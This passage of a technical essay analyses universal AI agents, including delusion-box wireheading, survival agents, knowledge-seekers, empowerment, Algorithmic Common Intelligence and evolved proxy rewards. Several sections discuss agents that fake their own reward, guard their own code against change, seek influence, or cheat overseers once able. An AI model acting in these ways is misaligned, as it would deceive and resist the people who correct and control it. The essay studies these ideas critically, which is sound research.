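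They define a survival agent for this setting, whose utility is 1 in every cycle in which its code is the code it started with, and 0 otherwise. The agent explores only while exploring seems safe. In one of their examples, action 0 makes the environment delete the agent for one cycle and then restore it. Once the agent assigns this a high enough probability, it never takes action 0 again, so it would never learn if the action had become harmless.

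Ring and Orseau argue that a reward-seeker with a delusion box turns into a survival agent. They consider a special case with only two programs, the agent's own and a "simpleton" that always makes the box show a reward of 0. While its own program is running, the agent sets its reward to 1. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, which is the survival agent's utility function. The argument for this case is close to a proof if the agent knows its environment and the box leaves the rest of its information untouched. They think the equivalence holds more widely, and it probably does, but they do not show it.

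The result would make the original source of the reward almost irrelevant. If an agent rewarded for proving theorems and another rewarded for growing tomatoes each had a box, both would set their reward to 1 and devote themselves to guarding their code.

The prediction-seeker also has to stay intact to use the box, but it is in a worse position. It can keep its predictions correct only by replacing everything it sees, so it cannot watch for threats. If it looks at the world in order to live longer, it makes prediction errors. The goal-seeker faces a similar conflict, and might first find or create a safe place in which to use the box. For the knowledge-seeker, survival is necessary but not enough. Ring and Orseau argue this using a closely related agent that gets a utility of 1 whenever a percept differs from its prediction. This agent has to be running to get that utility, but it could keep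 running without encountering anything it failed to predict.

Survival is a means to other goals for all four of these agents, but it is the survival agent's only goal, which its designers wrote in. The survival agent tries to preserve whatever code it started with, and that code has no other purpose. As with reward, the planning would work just as well if the goal were to get that code overwritten.

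### Surprise and information

Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agents use surprise as a measure of what they learn. After each percept $e$, one version receives utility $-\xi(e\mid h)$ and another $-\log_2\xi(e\mid h)$, where $\xi(e\mid h)$ is the probability the agent assigned to $e$ given the history and action $h$. Aslanides notes in *AIXIjs*, an online introduction to universal agents, that these agents differ from AIXI only in their utility functions. Like AIXI, they are Bayesian learners, and they use the same planning formula.

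Surprise is a good measure of learning when every environment is deterministic. Each hypothesis then gives the next percept a probability of 0 or 1. If the agent found a percept improbable, it had put most of its weight on hypotheses that gave that percept a probability of 0, and it has now discarded them.

Noise breaks the connection. A percept can be improbable under every hypothesis, including the true one, and then seeing it eliminates nothing. Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments*, corrected this with an agent that maximises expected information gain. In the form given by Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, its utility compares each hypothesis with the mixture. For a single percept the expected gain is

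$$V_I=\sum_\nu w_\nu\sum_e\nu(e)\log_2\frac{\nu(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $w_\nu$ is the present weight of hypothesis $\nu$. Splitting the logarithm gives

$$V_I=H(\xi)-\sum_\nu w_\nu H(\nu).$$

$H(\xi)$ is the surprise the agent expects now, and $H(\nu)$ is the surprise it would still expect if it knew that $\nu$ was true. The difference is the surprise that comes from ignorance. As Leike notes in his PhD thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), every $H(\nu)$ is zero for deterministic environments, so the two kinds of knowledge-seeker coincide.

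Orseau and colleagues show that the corrected agent does not treat noise as information, avoids inescapable traps, and learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI lacks this last ability, which is why a dogmatic prior can hold it to a prescribed policy. An information-seeker that was 99.9 per cent sure it would get no reward if it departed from the policy would still expect to gain up to 0.011 bits by departing, since the result could settle whether the threat was real. It would put this off while it had more to learn elsewhere, but would depart once it expected to learn less than that by following the policy. If the threat was real, the discovery would come too late to help an agent that cared about reward.

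Surprise-seekers have a further problem with hypotheses whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. In an example from Leike and Hutter, two equally likely hypotheses disagree about which percept follows action $\alpha$, but both give only a 10 per cent chance that any percept follows. After action $\beta$, both predict the same percept with probability one half. The agent can learn which hypothesis is right only by taking $\alpha$. But $\alpha$ has an entropy of about 0.43 bits and $\beta$ has 0.5, so a surprise-seeker that uses the raw probabilities chooses $\beta$. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to one removes the error. Leike and Hutter also prove that, for both kinds of knowledge-seeker, limit-computable policies can come arbitrarily close to optimal.

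### A silent room and a room of coin flips

Suppose an agent must choose one of two rooms to stay in. One room is silent, and every percept there is the same. In the other, a machine flips a fair coin once per cycle and shows the result. The agent already knows how both rooms work.

| What the agent values | Silent room, per cycle | Coin room, per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 1 | 0.5 |
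| Surprise, in bits | 0 | 1 |
| Information gain, in bits | 0 | 0 |

The prediction-seeker chooses the silent room, where it gets 100 out of 100 predictions right, compared with an average of 50 with the coin. The surprise-seeker chooses the coin and collects one bit per flip forever. The information-seeker subtracts, from each flip's one bit of surprise, the surprise that would remain for someone who knows the coin is fair. That is also one bit, so it is indifferent between the rooms. Surprise-seekers behave as expected in a simulated grid with one tile that emits random observations. They get stuck on the tile and fail to explore, while the information-seeker ignores it.

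The coin room has value for an information-seeking agent that does not yet know the coin's bias. If the coin is equally likely to be fair or double-headed, heads has a probability of 3/4 on the first flip, so $H(\xi)=0.81$ bits. The average of the two $H(\nu)$ is 0.5 bits, and the difference, 0.31 bits, is the value of the first flip. The expected total is 0.55 bits after two flips, 0.72 after three and 0.99 after ten. It cannot exceed 1 bit, because the agent began with only one bit of uncertainty about the coin.

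A universal agent has far more to learn, but the amount is still limited. If the shortest program for the true environment has 1,000 bits, its weight can rise from $2^{-1000}$ to at most 1, so percepts can supply at most 1,000 bits of evidence for it. As the agent approaches this limit, information gain gives it less and less reason to choose one action over another. Human curiosity about a subject can run out in the same way, but people usually have other goals.

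Wyeth and Hutter call the surprise-seekers a particularly interesting example of a utility other than reward. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it alone behaves as its designers intended when a delusion box is available. That is a good engineering reason to prefer it to a reward-seeker, but it doesn't make knowledge sensible as an only goal. The agent values a bit of information about the arrangement of sand on a beach as much as a bit about the cause of a disease, and nothing in its utility function would protect whatever it decides to study.

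Orseau is right that his agent needs no teacher, because the agent calculates its utility from its own probabilities. But someone still has to choose one of the three rows in the table, since those probabilities serve equally well for any of them.

### The dark room

Active inference, neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory of the brain, treats perception and action as two ways of reducing a quantity called free energy. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, the negative log probability of an organism's sensations according to its own model. An organism can reduce free energy by improving its model or by changing what it senses.

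Critics object that an organism with this aim should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, which animals do not do for long. Ring and Orseau's prediction-seeking agent does the equivalent, using its delusion box to replace its observations with predictable ones.

Defenders of active inference usually reply that the organism's model includes expectations from evolution about the states its body needs, such as being warm, fed and in company. For an animal with such a model, starving in the dark is very surprising. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to being fed on any day and 0.1 to being hungry. In the dark room the animal is certain to be hungry, so its surprise is $-\log_2 0.1$, or 3.3 bits, per day. If it forages and finds food on four days in five, its average surprise is 0.8 bits per day, so it minimizes surprise by leaving the room.

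This answers the objection, but the 0.9 is no longer a forecast. After a month in the room, an ordinary predictor would give hunger a probability close to 1 and no longer be surprised by it. The animal must keep expecting food however long it goes without, or it will adjust to starvation. So it needs one set of probabilities for what will happen if it acts in a certain way, which it should revise with experience, and another for what would suit it, which experience must not weaken.

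A universal predictor has only the first set. A silent room is among the easiest things for it to predict, so under Solomonoff's theory a prediction-seeker has no reason to leave. The animal leaves the room because of the second set.

### Preferences written as probabilities

The second set of probabilities can express any preference over a finite list of outcomes. Given a utility $u(o)$ for each outcome $o$, define

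$$p(o)=\frac{2^{u(o)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{o'}2^{u(o')}.$$

Then $\log_2p(o)=u(o)-\log_2Z$. Since $Z$ is the same for every outcome, ranking actions by expected $\log_2p(o)$ gives the same order as ranking them by expected utility.

Suppose an animal gets utility 3 from being warm, 1 from being cool and 0 from being cold. The formula gives these states probabilities of 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09, so we can describe the animal as expecting to be warm. If we reverse the signs of the utilities, the probabilities become 0.08, 0.31 and 0.62, and we can describe the animal as expecting to be cold. Because the method works equally well for both sets of utilities, it re-describes a preference the animal already has and cannot explain why the animal prefers warmth.

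The notation can change what an agent does if the agent tries to match $p$ instead of maximising the expected value of its logarithm. *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control* (2021) traces the combination of utility-seeking and information-seeking to objectives that minimise a divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The best-known divergence between the outcomes $q$ that an action produces and the preferred outcomes $p$ is

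$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_o q(o)\log_2\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}=-H(q)-\sum_o q(o)\log_2p(o).$$

Minimising the divergence means seeking outcomes with a high $p$ and, because of the term $H(q)$, variety. For the animal that expects to be fed with probability 0.9, an action that feeds it with certainty has a divergence of 0.15 bits, while one that feeds it with probability 0.9 has a divergence of zero. If the animal minimised divergence, it would turn down the certain meal. The variety term also measures the same thing as Orseau's first utility, so it rewards noise as well as information.

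A real derivation would have to fix $p$ without looking at the animal's preferences first. Active inference suggests a way to do this, since $p$ is supposed to reflect the states in which organisms of that kind are usually found. If we could count those states and infer the preferences from the counts, the theory would make a substantive claim. The simple version of that claim seems to be false. A Pacific salmon swims up a river to spawn, though it does so only once, at the end of a life of several years. If spawning takes ten days out of 1,400, its frequency is 1/140 and its surprise is about 7 bits.

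A defender could say that we should count only what successful ancestors did at the same stage of life. The salmon's ancestors all reproduced, so at that stage the probability of spawning is close to 1. This gives the right answer, but only because "successful" already means that the ancestors reproduced. Selection among ancestors explains the preference for spawning, and would explain it just as well if we called the preference a desire instead of a prediction. (Log scores do measure a lineage's growth rate in some settings, but there the bets belong to a whole population.) Selection is a promising causal explanation of where an animal's utility comes from, but it depends very little on the idea that the animal is trying to predict.

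### Do universal agents maximise empowerment?

Empowerment is a measure of how much influence an agent has over its own future. If an agent can bring about four distinguishable results by choosing among four actions, its empowerment is 2 bits. If all its actions lead to the same result, it is 0. Formally, empowerment is the mutual information between the agent's next few actions $z$ and the history $h'$ that follows, for whichever way $p$ of choosing the actions makes this largest:

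$$\mathcal I=\max_p I(z;h').$$

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) claim in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* that AIXI maximises this kind of influence as a by-product of acting optimally. If that were right, universal agents would have a drive to gain influence even if nobody gave them that goal.

To get from AIXI to active inference, they first apply the translation described above, which turns the value $Q(a)$ of each action into a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)}$. The best action is then also the most probable one, so the translation is harmless, but it adds no information about AIXI's goals.

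The argument about empowerment uses Self-AIXI, the agent that predicts its own actions with a mixture $\zeta$. Exact empowerment is hard to compute, so researchers often replace the true probabilities of the actions, given what followed, by an approximation. Hayashi and Takahashi let AIXI's optimal policy $\pi^*$ play the part of the true probabilities and $\zeta$ the part of the approximation. Over several steps $i$, the variational empowerment is then

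$$\mathcal E=\max_{\zeta}\Big[-\sum_i D(\pi^*_i\,\|\,\zeta_i)\Big]+\mathcal I,$$

where each divergence is averaged over histories. As Self-AIXI learns, its self-predictions approach $\pi^*$ and the divergences approach zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that $\mathcal E$ has reached its maximum and that AIXI therefore maximises empowerment.

The conclusion does not follow, because the two maxima are taken over different things. Empowerment is usually a maximum over ways of choosing actions. Here the actions come from $\pi^*$, which reward has already determined, and learning improves only the approximation $\zeta$. When the divergences vanish, the agent accurately estimates its influence under $\pi^*$, but that influence may be small. AIXI normally chooses its next action deterministically, and an action that the history already determines shares no information with anything that comes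 after it.

A choice between two doors shows the difference. The left door leads to four buttons that light four different lamps, and a reward of 0.5 per cycle. The right door leads to a cell where nothing the agent does has any effect, and a reward of 1 per cycle. An AIXI agent that knows this goes right and locks itself in, where it has no empowerment instead of the 2 bits it would have had behind the left door. Self-AIXI learns to predict that it will go right, its divergence from $\pi^*$ falls to zero, and by Hayashi and Takahashi's criterion it has maximised its variational empowerment.

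Other steps in the argument are also doubtful. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's performance approaches AIXI's, which is different from approaching its policy. If two actions always earn the same reward, Self-AIXI can match AIXI's performance while always taking the other one, and the divergence never shrinks. The divergence is also missing from Catt and colleagues' decision rule. Hayashi and Takahashi add it, so that the agent picks the action with the highest value of

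$$Q(a)-\lambda\ln\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\zeta(a)}.$$

An agent that could calculate $\pi^*(a)$ would not need to approximate it. The sign of $\lambda$ is also a problem, because Hayashi and Takahashi make it positive in one place and negative in another. Suppose two actions have equal $Q$, $\pi^*$ gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and $\zeta$ gives them 0.5 each. With $\lambda=1$, the rule subtracts 0.59 from the first action's score and adds 1.61 to the second's, which pushes the agent away from the optimal policy. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that the added term can drop out when the optimal policy is deterministic, which would leave the original Self-AIXI with no bonus for empowerment.

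AIXI often has reason to keep its options open. Suppose that each lever in a room has an independent one in four chance of being a lever that pays a reward in every cycle, and that the agent has plenty of time to test them. The probability that at least one lever pays is 0.68 in a room with four levers and 0.25 in a room with one. AIXI prefers the room with four levers because of the reward they may bring, and it loses this preference if it already knows that none of them pays. Hayashi and Takahashi want to show that agents seek power even without such an advantage. An agent whose utility function was empowerment would do so, but AIXI has a different utility function.

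## Algorithmic Common Intelligence: learning what is right from a surviving history

Every ancestor of every animal alive today lived long enough to reproduce. In *Beyond Rewards and Values*, Akira Pyinya (2022) proposed that such a history of survival can replace AIXI's reward. An agent would infer from the history how its ancestors behaved and continue to behave the same way. Pyinya, who published the idea on the forum LessWrong, calls it Algorithmic Common Intelligence (ACI), after the common law, in which courts decide new cases by following precedents.

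### An agent without a reward channel

Pyinya finds two barriers in AIXI, one between the agent and its environment and one between rewards and everything else the agent perceives. ACI removes only the second. The agent remembers all its perceptions and actions and has a universal prior over policies, the programs that could have produced those actions. Solomonoff induction gives each policy a probability, and the agent draws a policy according to these probabilities to choose its next action. If the policies that recommend turning left have a combined probability of 0.7, the agent has a 70% chance of turning left.

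Such an agent can only continue what is in its memory, so the memory must start with good examples, which people provide if the agent is a machine. In Pyinya's example, people operate a robot that makes paperclips, obtains its materials legally and keeps itself running. The ACI agent learns all of this together, including which aims come first, and does not treat obeying the law as a means to more paperclips. It then works alone for a while before people judge its actions and keep the right ones as further examples.

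For an organism, the examples come from its evolutionary history. Pyinya argues that all the actions of a living individual and its ancestors must have been right, at least in their own environments, because otherwise the individual would not exist. This claim is too strong, because an ancestor could have fallen out of a tree, broken an arm and still had offspring later. Reproduction shows that the ancestor's life as a whole went well enough, but it doesn't show which actions helped.

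### Precedent, judgment, goal and utility

Pyinya gave formal definitions in *ACI #3* in May 2023. A world is a history extended into a possible future. The judgment function $J$ gives 1 to a history or world in which the agent does the right thing, and 0 to any other. A precedent $h^*$ is a history to which $J$ gives 1 at every stage. The agent's goal for some future time is the world that is most likely to receive a 1, and the expected utility of a world $w$ is that likelihood:

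$$U_{h^*}(w)=P(J(w)=1\mid w).$$

The value of a policy is the average utility of the worlds it may lead to, and a reward is the difference in value between a history and an earlier part of it. AIXI starts with rewards, whereas ACI derives them last. In a simple example from a later post, *ACI#8*, if 0101010101 is right, a longer string that keeps alternating is probably right too, because the same short program can print both.

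These definitions replaced an earlier attempt, which Pyinya now labels "A Failed Approach". The earlier version inferred one distribution over policies from the precedent and another from the possible world, on the assumption that the agent behaves rightly there. Utility was the negative divergence between the two:

$$U(w,h^*)=-D\big(P(\pi\mid h^*)\,\|\,P(\pi\mid w)\big).$$

Pyinya says only that this version had many errors, but one problem is that it can give the highest utility to a future in which an animal starves. Suppose the precedent leaves it equally likely that the animal's policy is "turn left" or "go towards food". A future in which its behaviour raises the probability of "turn left" to 0.9 has a divergence of 0.74 bits, so its utility is −0.74. A future in an empty corridor, where the animal would walk on under either policy, has a divergence of 0 and therefore the highest possible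 utility, although the animal starves. The 2023 definition avoids this by scoring a future according to whether it is right, but it still needs a way to estimate that.

### The theorem about goals

The main theorem of *ACI #3* is that an agent's goal is the most probable continuation of its precedent. If this is true, we can also use Solomonoff's theory of prediction to find goals.

Pyinya's proof writes a judgment into the sequence after each perception and action. Call the resulting sequence $J^+(w)$. The utility of $w$ is then the probability that its last judgment is 1, given the rest:

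$$U_{h^*}(w)=\frac{P(J^+(w)\text{ and }J(w)=1)}{P(J^+(w))}.$$

A program of fixed length can print a string of ones, so Pyinya assumes that the judgments change the probability of every world by a fixed amount. He replaces the numerator with $P(w)-C_1$ and the denominator with $P(w)-C_2$, where $C_1>C_2$. The fraction then increases with $P(w)$, so the most probable world has the highest utility.

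The mistake is to subtract fixed constants from the probabilities. Adding $c$ bits to a program divides its hypothesis's weight by $2^c$, so a fixed added length changes probabilities by a fixed factor. For two worlds with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, subtracting 0.05 in the numerator and 0.02 in the denominator gives utilities of 0.92 and 0.63, as the theorem requires. But if the judgments multiply the probabilities by 0.45 in the numerator and 0.5 in the denominator, both worlds have a utility of 0.9, and the theorem's conclusion no longer follows. Subtraction also fails for long histories, because their probabilities soon fall below any fixed constant, making the numerator negative.

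The tie arises because every judgment in a precedent is a 1, so a predictor that learns from it will predict another 1 whatever the agent does. Pyinya considers a related case, the "carefree" agent for whom everything is right. He argues that such an agent would probably follow a simple policy, so a complicated precedent is some evidence that the agent is not carefree, though it doesn't show which parts of the complicated behaviour mattered.

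A better proof would not fix the theorem, because a future can be a common continuation of right histories without being the one most likely to be right. Suppose 1,000 animals with the same precedent can drink at a river or a spring, and "right" means surviving to reproduce.

| Place | Animals | Survivors | Chance of surviving | Share of all survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 900 | 810 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
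| Spring | 100 | 99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

By Pyinya's definition the goal is to drink at the spring, where an animal is most likely to survive. The most probable continuation of a surviving history is to drink at the river. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{right}\mid w)=\frac{P(w\mid\text{right})\,P(\text{right})}{P(w)},$$

so the two agree only if we can ignore $P(w)$, which measures how common a future is whether or not it is right. Anyone who has only the survivors' records can calculate the last column of the table but not the one before it.

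### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

*ACI #3* also claims, without proof, that this utility obeys the four axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which apply to preferences between lotteries, or gambles with known odds. An agent must be able to compare any two lotteries, and its preferences must not be circular. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, must not change how the agent ranks them.

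An agent satisfies all four axioms if it gives each world a fixed number and ranks lotteries by their average. *ACI#8* defines the value of a lottery $x$ in this way, with $R$ standing for "the agent does the right thing":

$$V(x)=\sum_w P(R\mid w)\,P(x=w).$$

Pyinya's claim is therefore true of this ranking. But it would also be true of an agent that ranked lotteries by the probability of doing the wrong thing, so the axioms don't support the idea that utility comes from precedent.

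It is less clear that an ACI agent would act on the ranking. The 2022 version of the agent picks its policy by chance. *ACI #3* adds that an agent should not simply maximise this utility, because each new data point in the precedent changes it. An agent could therefore satisfy the axioms every day and still pay to exchange A for B on Monday and B for A on Tuesday.

A commenter on *ACI#8* suggested comparing ACI with the work of the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey, who assigned desirability to propositions. Pyinya replied that Jeffrey starts from given preferences, while ACI can derive them from examples of doing right. He added that his older posts may contain many errors.

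### Later versions

In *ACI#9*, a later summary of the theory, the link between rightness and prediction is no longer a theorem but a definition. If $A$ is a sequence of right examples and $B$ a possible future, then

$$P(R\mid AB)=M(AB\mid A),$$

where $M$ is the probability that Solomonoff induction gives to $B$ as the continuation of $A$. This removes the faulty proof but brings back a difficulty that Pyinya himself had raised in *ACI #3*: an agent may have several right choices, whereas a sequence has only one continuation. The probabilities of rival continuations add up to at most 1. If two paths are both perfectly safe, the definition must give at least one of them a probability of ½ or less of being right. It also penalises length. If each step is predictable with probability 0.9, a future of ten steps scores 0.35 and one of twenty steps scores 0.12. The formula can rank futures of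 equal length by how much they resemble the past, but it is misleading to call the result a probability of being right.

The agent in *ACI#9* makes two predictions, one about the right thing to do and one about the outside world. It leaves a dark room because its ancestors nearly always left such places and none passed on a memory of starving in one. Defenders of active inference also need expectations that persist despite contrary experience, and Pyinya's proposal has the advantage of explaining where they come from.

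Other posts change the aim of the theory. *ACI#6* removes the barrier between agent and environment and describes agents from outside, by how much information their present state contains about their past and future. Pyinya presents this version as descriptive decision theory, which explains why individuals feel that they are choosing but doesn't recommend choices. In *ACI#4* (July 2023), he argues that no agent can keep its utility function fixed while improving itself, because it cannot reliably pass its values to a smarter successor. *ACI#5* describes an agent as responsible for its own values. Both posts fit a theory in which new precedents keep changing the utility, but they make it more important to know how new events become precedents.

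### When the food moves

Suppose an animal's ancestors came to a fork in the path 10,000 times. They always turned left, and food always happened to be on the left. The animal now comes to a fork where it can smell food on the right.

Two policies give probability 1 to every past turn in the precedent. "Turn left" has a program of 20 bits and "go towards the smell of food" has one of 50 bits, so the universal prior gives the first policy $2^{30}$, or about a billion, times as much weight as the second. The precedent leaves this ratio unchanged because both policies fit it equally well, and another 10,000 left turns would not alter it. If these are the only two policies, turning left has a utility of almost 1 and turning right has a utility of about one billionth. The animal therefore turns left and goes hungry. It would turn right and eat if the reference machine swapped the two program lengths.

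Describing the future more fully does not help much. In the precedent, every ancestor turned left and ate. The animal can now either turn left and go hungry or turn right and eat, so each choice breaks one of these two patterns.

The objection from accompanying traits is that ACI treats everything regular in a surviving history as right, including what made no difference to survival or helped only because of circumstances that have since changed. Suppose an organism's ancestors turned left and found food there. Selection favoured eating, and turning left merely accompanied survival, since ancestors that turned left would have starved if the food had been on the right. But we may not be able to tell this from a record of what actually happened.

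Adding the dead to the record does not always solve the problem. Relatives that turned right at the old forks starved, which is what we would expect whether left turns or food kept the others alive. A single ancestor that found food on the right and went to it would be more useful, because it would rule out "always turn left". The dead do help us judge other traits. Suppose all these animals, including those that starved, scratched an ear before choosing a path. Among the survivors, scratching is as regular as turning left. Including the dead shows that the animals that starved also scratched, but did not turn left.

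*ACI#6* uses a famous case of survivorship bias to explain goals. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald examined the bullet holes in aircraft that had returned from combat. He recommended adding armour where these aircraft had the least damage, because most aircraft hit there had not come back. Pyinya argues that an individual, similarly, can remember only what was compatible with its own survival, so it will find that its body has never been extremely hot and will come to regard avoiding heat as one of its goals. In *ACI#9* he calls this survivorship bias "a feature, not a bug".

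However, Wald found his answer by thinking about the missing aircraft. A predictor trained only on returning aircraft would expect more bullet holes in the usual places, and the definition in *ACI#9* would count a future with those holes as right. An agent can learn from survivorship bias what has been compatible with its survival, but not what its survival depended on.

*Beyond Rewards and Values* acknowledges a similar problem for machines. An agent may learn to avoid punishment when its teachers wanted it to obey the law. The two policies lead to almost the same behaviour until the agent can cheat the police. Pyinya's remedy is another round of human judgment. Correction is slower in a lineage. If a few descendants turn right by accident, they eat and reproduce, and later generations have a precedent that includes food on the right.

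### Past survival and future survival

One reader objected that survival up to now doesn't make a way of life durable, since extinctions are common. Pyinya replied that this is why organisms today don't have the genes of extinct species, and that every ancestor of a living organism survived until it reproduced.

The reply is true, but it concerns a lineage's past and not its future. At a 1 per cent risk of extinction per generation, about 37 per cent of lineages last 100 generations. At a 5 per cent risk, about 0.6 per cent do. Those few survivors have the same unbroken history as the survivors at the lower risk, but they still face a 5 per cent risk in the next generation.

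Pyinya can still argue that surviving histories are the best evidence available. That is often reasonable when conditions change slowly, as is induction generally. It justifies the agent's relying on its precedent until conditions change, but not defining the right future as the one that resembles the past.

### Doing better than the examples

An agent that continues its examples might never outperform them, depending partly on how it uses its predictions. Suppose it learns chess from players who find the best move nine times in ten and otherwise make random mistakes. If it draws its policy at random, as in 2022, it will make mistakes about as often as they do. If it always takes the most probable move, it will play the best move every time and beat its teachers. But it will repeat any mistake that most of its teachers made in the same position.

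In *A Brief Introduction to Algorithmic Common Intelligence, ACI*, Pyinya makes the larger claim that an ACI agent can grasp the "underlying intent" of its precedents. *ACI#9* compares this with puzzles from Copycat, a project on analogy. In one puzzle, abc changes to abd, and the solver has to change another string in the same way. One rule replaces the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet, and another replaces it with d. Both fit the example, but the first turns ijk into ijl and the second turns it into ijd. Most people would choose ijl, which may well be what the puzzle's author intended, but the example itself doesn't give them that preference. In ACI, the choice has to come from the universal prior, as did the choice between turning left and following the smell of food.

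There is also a conflict with Pyinya's argument that ACI is safe. According to *ACI#9*, no superintelligence would take extreme measures to pursue this kind of utility, because those measures would be part of the predicted future and make it less like the examples. The same reasoning counts against harmless innovations. The first people to cook their food also departed from a long precedent, so by this standard cooking was less likely to be right than eating food raw.

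### Who supplies the judgments?

A commenter on *Beyond Rewards and Values* raised the objection closest to the regress of utilities. He wrote that ACI relies on a "caretaker" who decides what to teach the agent and when. If the caretaker is another AI, it must have learned what is right from somewhere, and so on without end. Pyinya answered that the caretaker is natural or artificial selection, which works like a filter. He accepted that this part of his theory lies outside the agent, just as the source of AIXI's rewards does.

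The answer works better for natural selection than for artificial selection. Natural selection can produce a surviving history without a further evaluator, because its causes have no utilities. In artificial selection the regress continues, because the people who choose a machine's examples already want something.

But the theory also needs the judgment function, which labels that history "right". Selection removes lineages and does not label anything. Pyinya's definitions would work just as well if $J$ gave 1 to the histories of lineages that died out, and a predictor trained on those histories would have a utility function too. He could reply that extinct lineages have no descendants to follow their example. This explains why living animals behave like survivors, though not why they ought to. (The evolutionary origin of our values can even be a reason to distrust them, according to the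 debunking arguments that Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, apply to AI.)

New events raise the same difficulty. *ACI #3* allows judgments to arrive late, as when video game players learn only at the end of a round whether they have won. For a lineage, the result may arrive generations later. In the version he withdrew, Pyinya used the utility function itself to judge whether new actions were right, because waiting for evolution would be too slow. An animal that wrongly valued left turns would then count each new left turn as right and add it to the precedent.

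Without the labels, there is still a causal explanation through inheritance, which needs neither a judgment function nor Solomonoff induction. An animal inherits genes rather than a record of everything its ancestors perceived and did. Those genes help to build a body with certain dispositions, including whatever internal rewards make it seek food. Pyinya allows for this when he writes that real organisms can store their history only in a compressed form that loses information. At the new fork, an animal whose inherited nervous system responds to the smell of food will turn right, while one with a fixed habit of turning left will go hungry, even if their ancestors left identical histories.

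## Reward as evolution's proxy for fitness

An inherited liking for the smell of food guides an animal's actions as reward guides AIXI's, but no teacher supplies it. The liking evolved because animals with less useful likings left fewer descendants.

Fitness, here meaning lifetime reproductive success, determines which animals' traits become more common, while reward guides an animal's choices from moment to moment. A proxy reward is an internal reward that differs from fitness but tends to raise it. For example, drinking does not itself produce offspring, but animals that never felt thirsty would have had very few.

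### The search for a reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treat the choice of a reward as a search problem. They start with a learning agent $A$ and a set $\mathcal R_A$ of reward functions that it could be born with, and define the optimal reward as the one that leads to the highest average fitness. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later wrote the definition as a formula:

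$$r^*=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\;\mathbb E_{E\sim P}\;\mathbb E_{h\sim\langle A(r),E\rangle}\,[F(h)]$$

Here $E$ is an environment drawn from the range $P$ of environments in which the agent might be born. The history $h$ is the agent's whole life there as it learns from reward $r$, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. The two expectations average over environments and over chance events within each one. The agent receives only $r$ and may know nothing about $F$.

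The formula resembles Orseau and Ring's formula for an agent computed by its environment. Orseau and Ring search over the agent's whole program, whereas Singh and colleagues fix the learning method, search only over the agent's rewards, and use fitness in place of the designers' utility. In a computer experiment, people still decide what counts as fitness, but in nature nobody has to, so an animal's reward can be a base-level utility in the causal sense.

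Since $\mathcal R_A$ includes rewards that simply measure fitness, the best reward can never do worse than fitness. The experiments show how much better it can do and what it rewards.

### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the hungry-thirsty task, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water, and their locations vary from life to life. Eating stops the agent's hunger for one step and adds 1 to its fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. After it drinks, its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much future reward each action will bring in each situation and corrects the estimates with experience.

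Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gives a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry almost all the time, so the top row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the agent's reward by 0.04 per step, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. All the reward functions that beat the best fitness-based one penalised thirst in this way, and performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some other reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much longer, but those agents ate too little.

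The penalty probably helps because its effect is immediate. With a fitness-based reward, the agent gets no reward for its first drink. It doesn't learn that water is useful until the value of later meals has spread back through its estimates, one situation at a time. A penalty for thirst makes the first drink worthwhile by itself. The water's location changes from life to life, so the inherited reward cannot contain it, and each agent has to learn the way there.

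A second task produced something like play. Two boxes stand in corners of the grid, and an agent eats by opening a closed box and taking the food on the next step, before the food escapes. In the harsher version, the boxes are empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the agent does until then can raise its fitness. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave −0.01 for being hungry while one box was half open and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening boxes, and when the food arrived they immediately ate at nearly their full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that they could get food from the boxes.

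Real animals also do things that bring no immediate benefit. In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat. If animals liked exploring only because it had led to food before, the liking would fade when food stopped following, but it does not, and children explore very soon after birth. Singh and colleagues conclude that evolution built these rewards in, and that they differ from hunger only in how directly they contribute to reproduction.

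The largest effect came from a foraging task. A worm lies at the end of one of three corridors, and the agent sees it only on reaching it. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The agent learns a model from experience and plans with it, but the model predicts what comes next from the present observation alone, which doesn't contain everything relevant. The candidate rewards combined eating with novelty, measured as $1-1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same situation.

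| Reward | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent acts at random | 60.5 |
| Eating (weight 0.147) and novelty (weight 0.989) | 408.7 |

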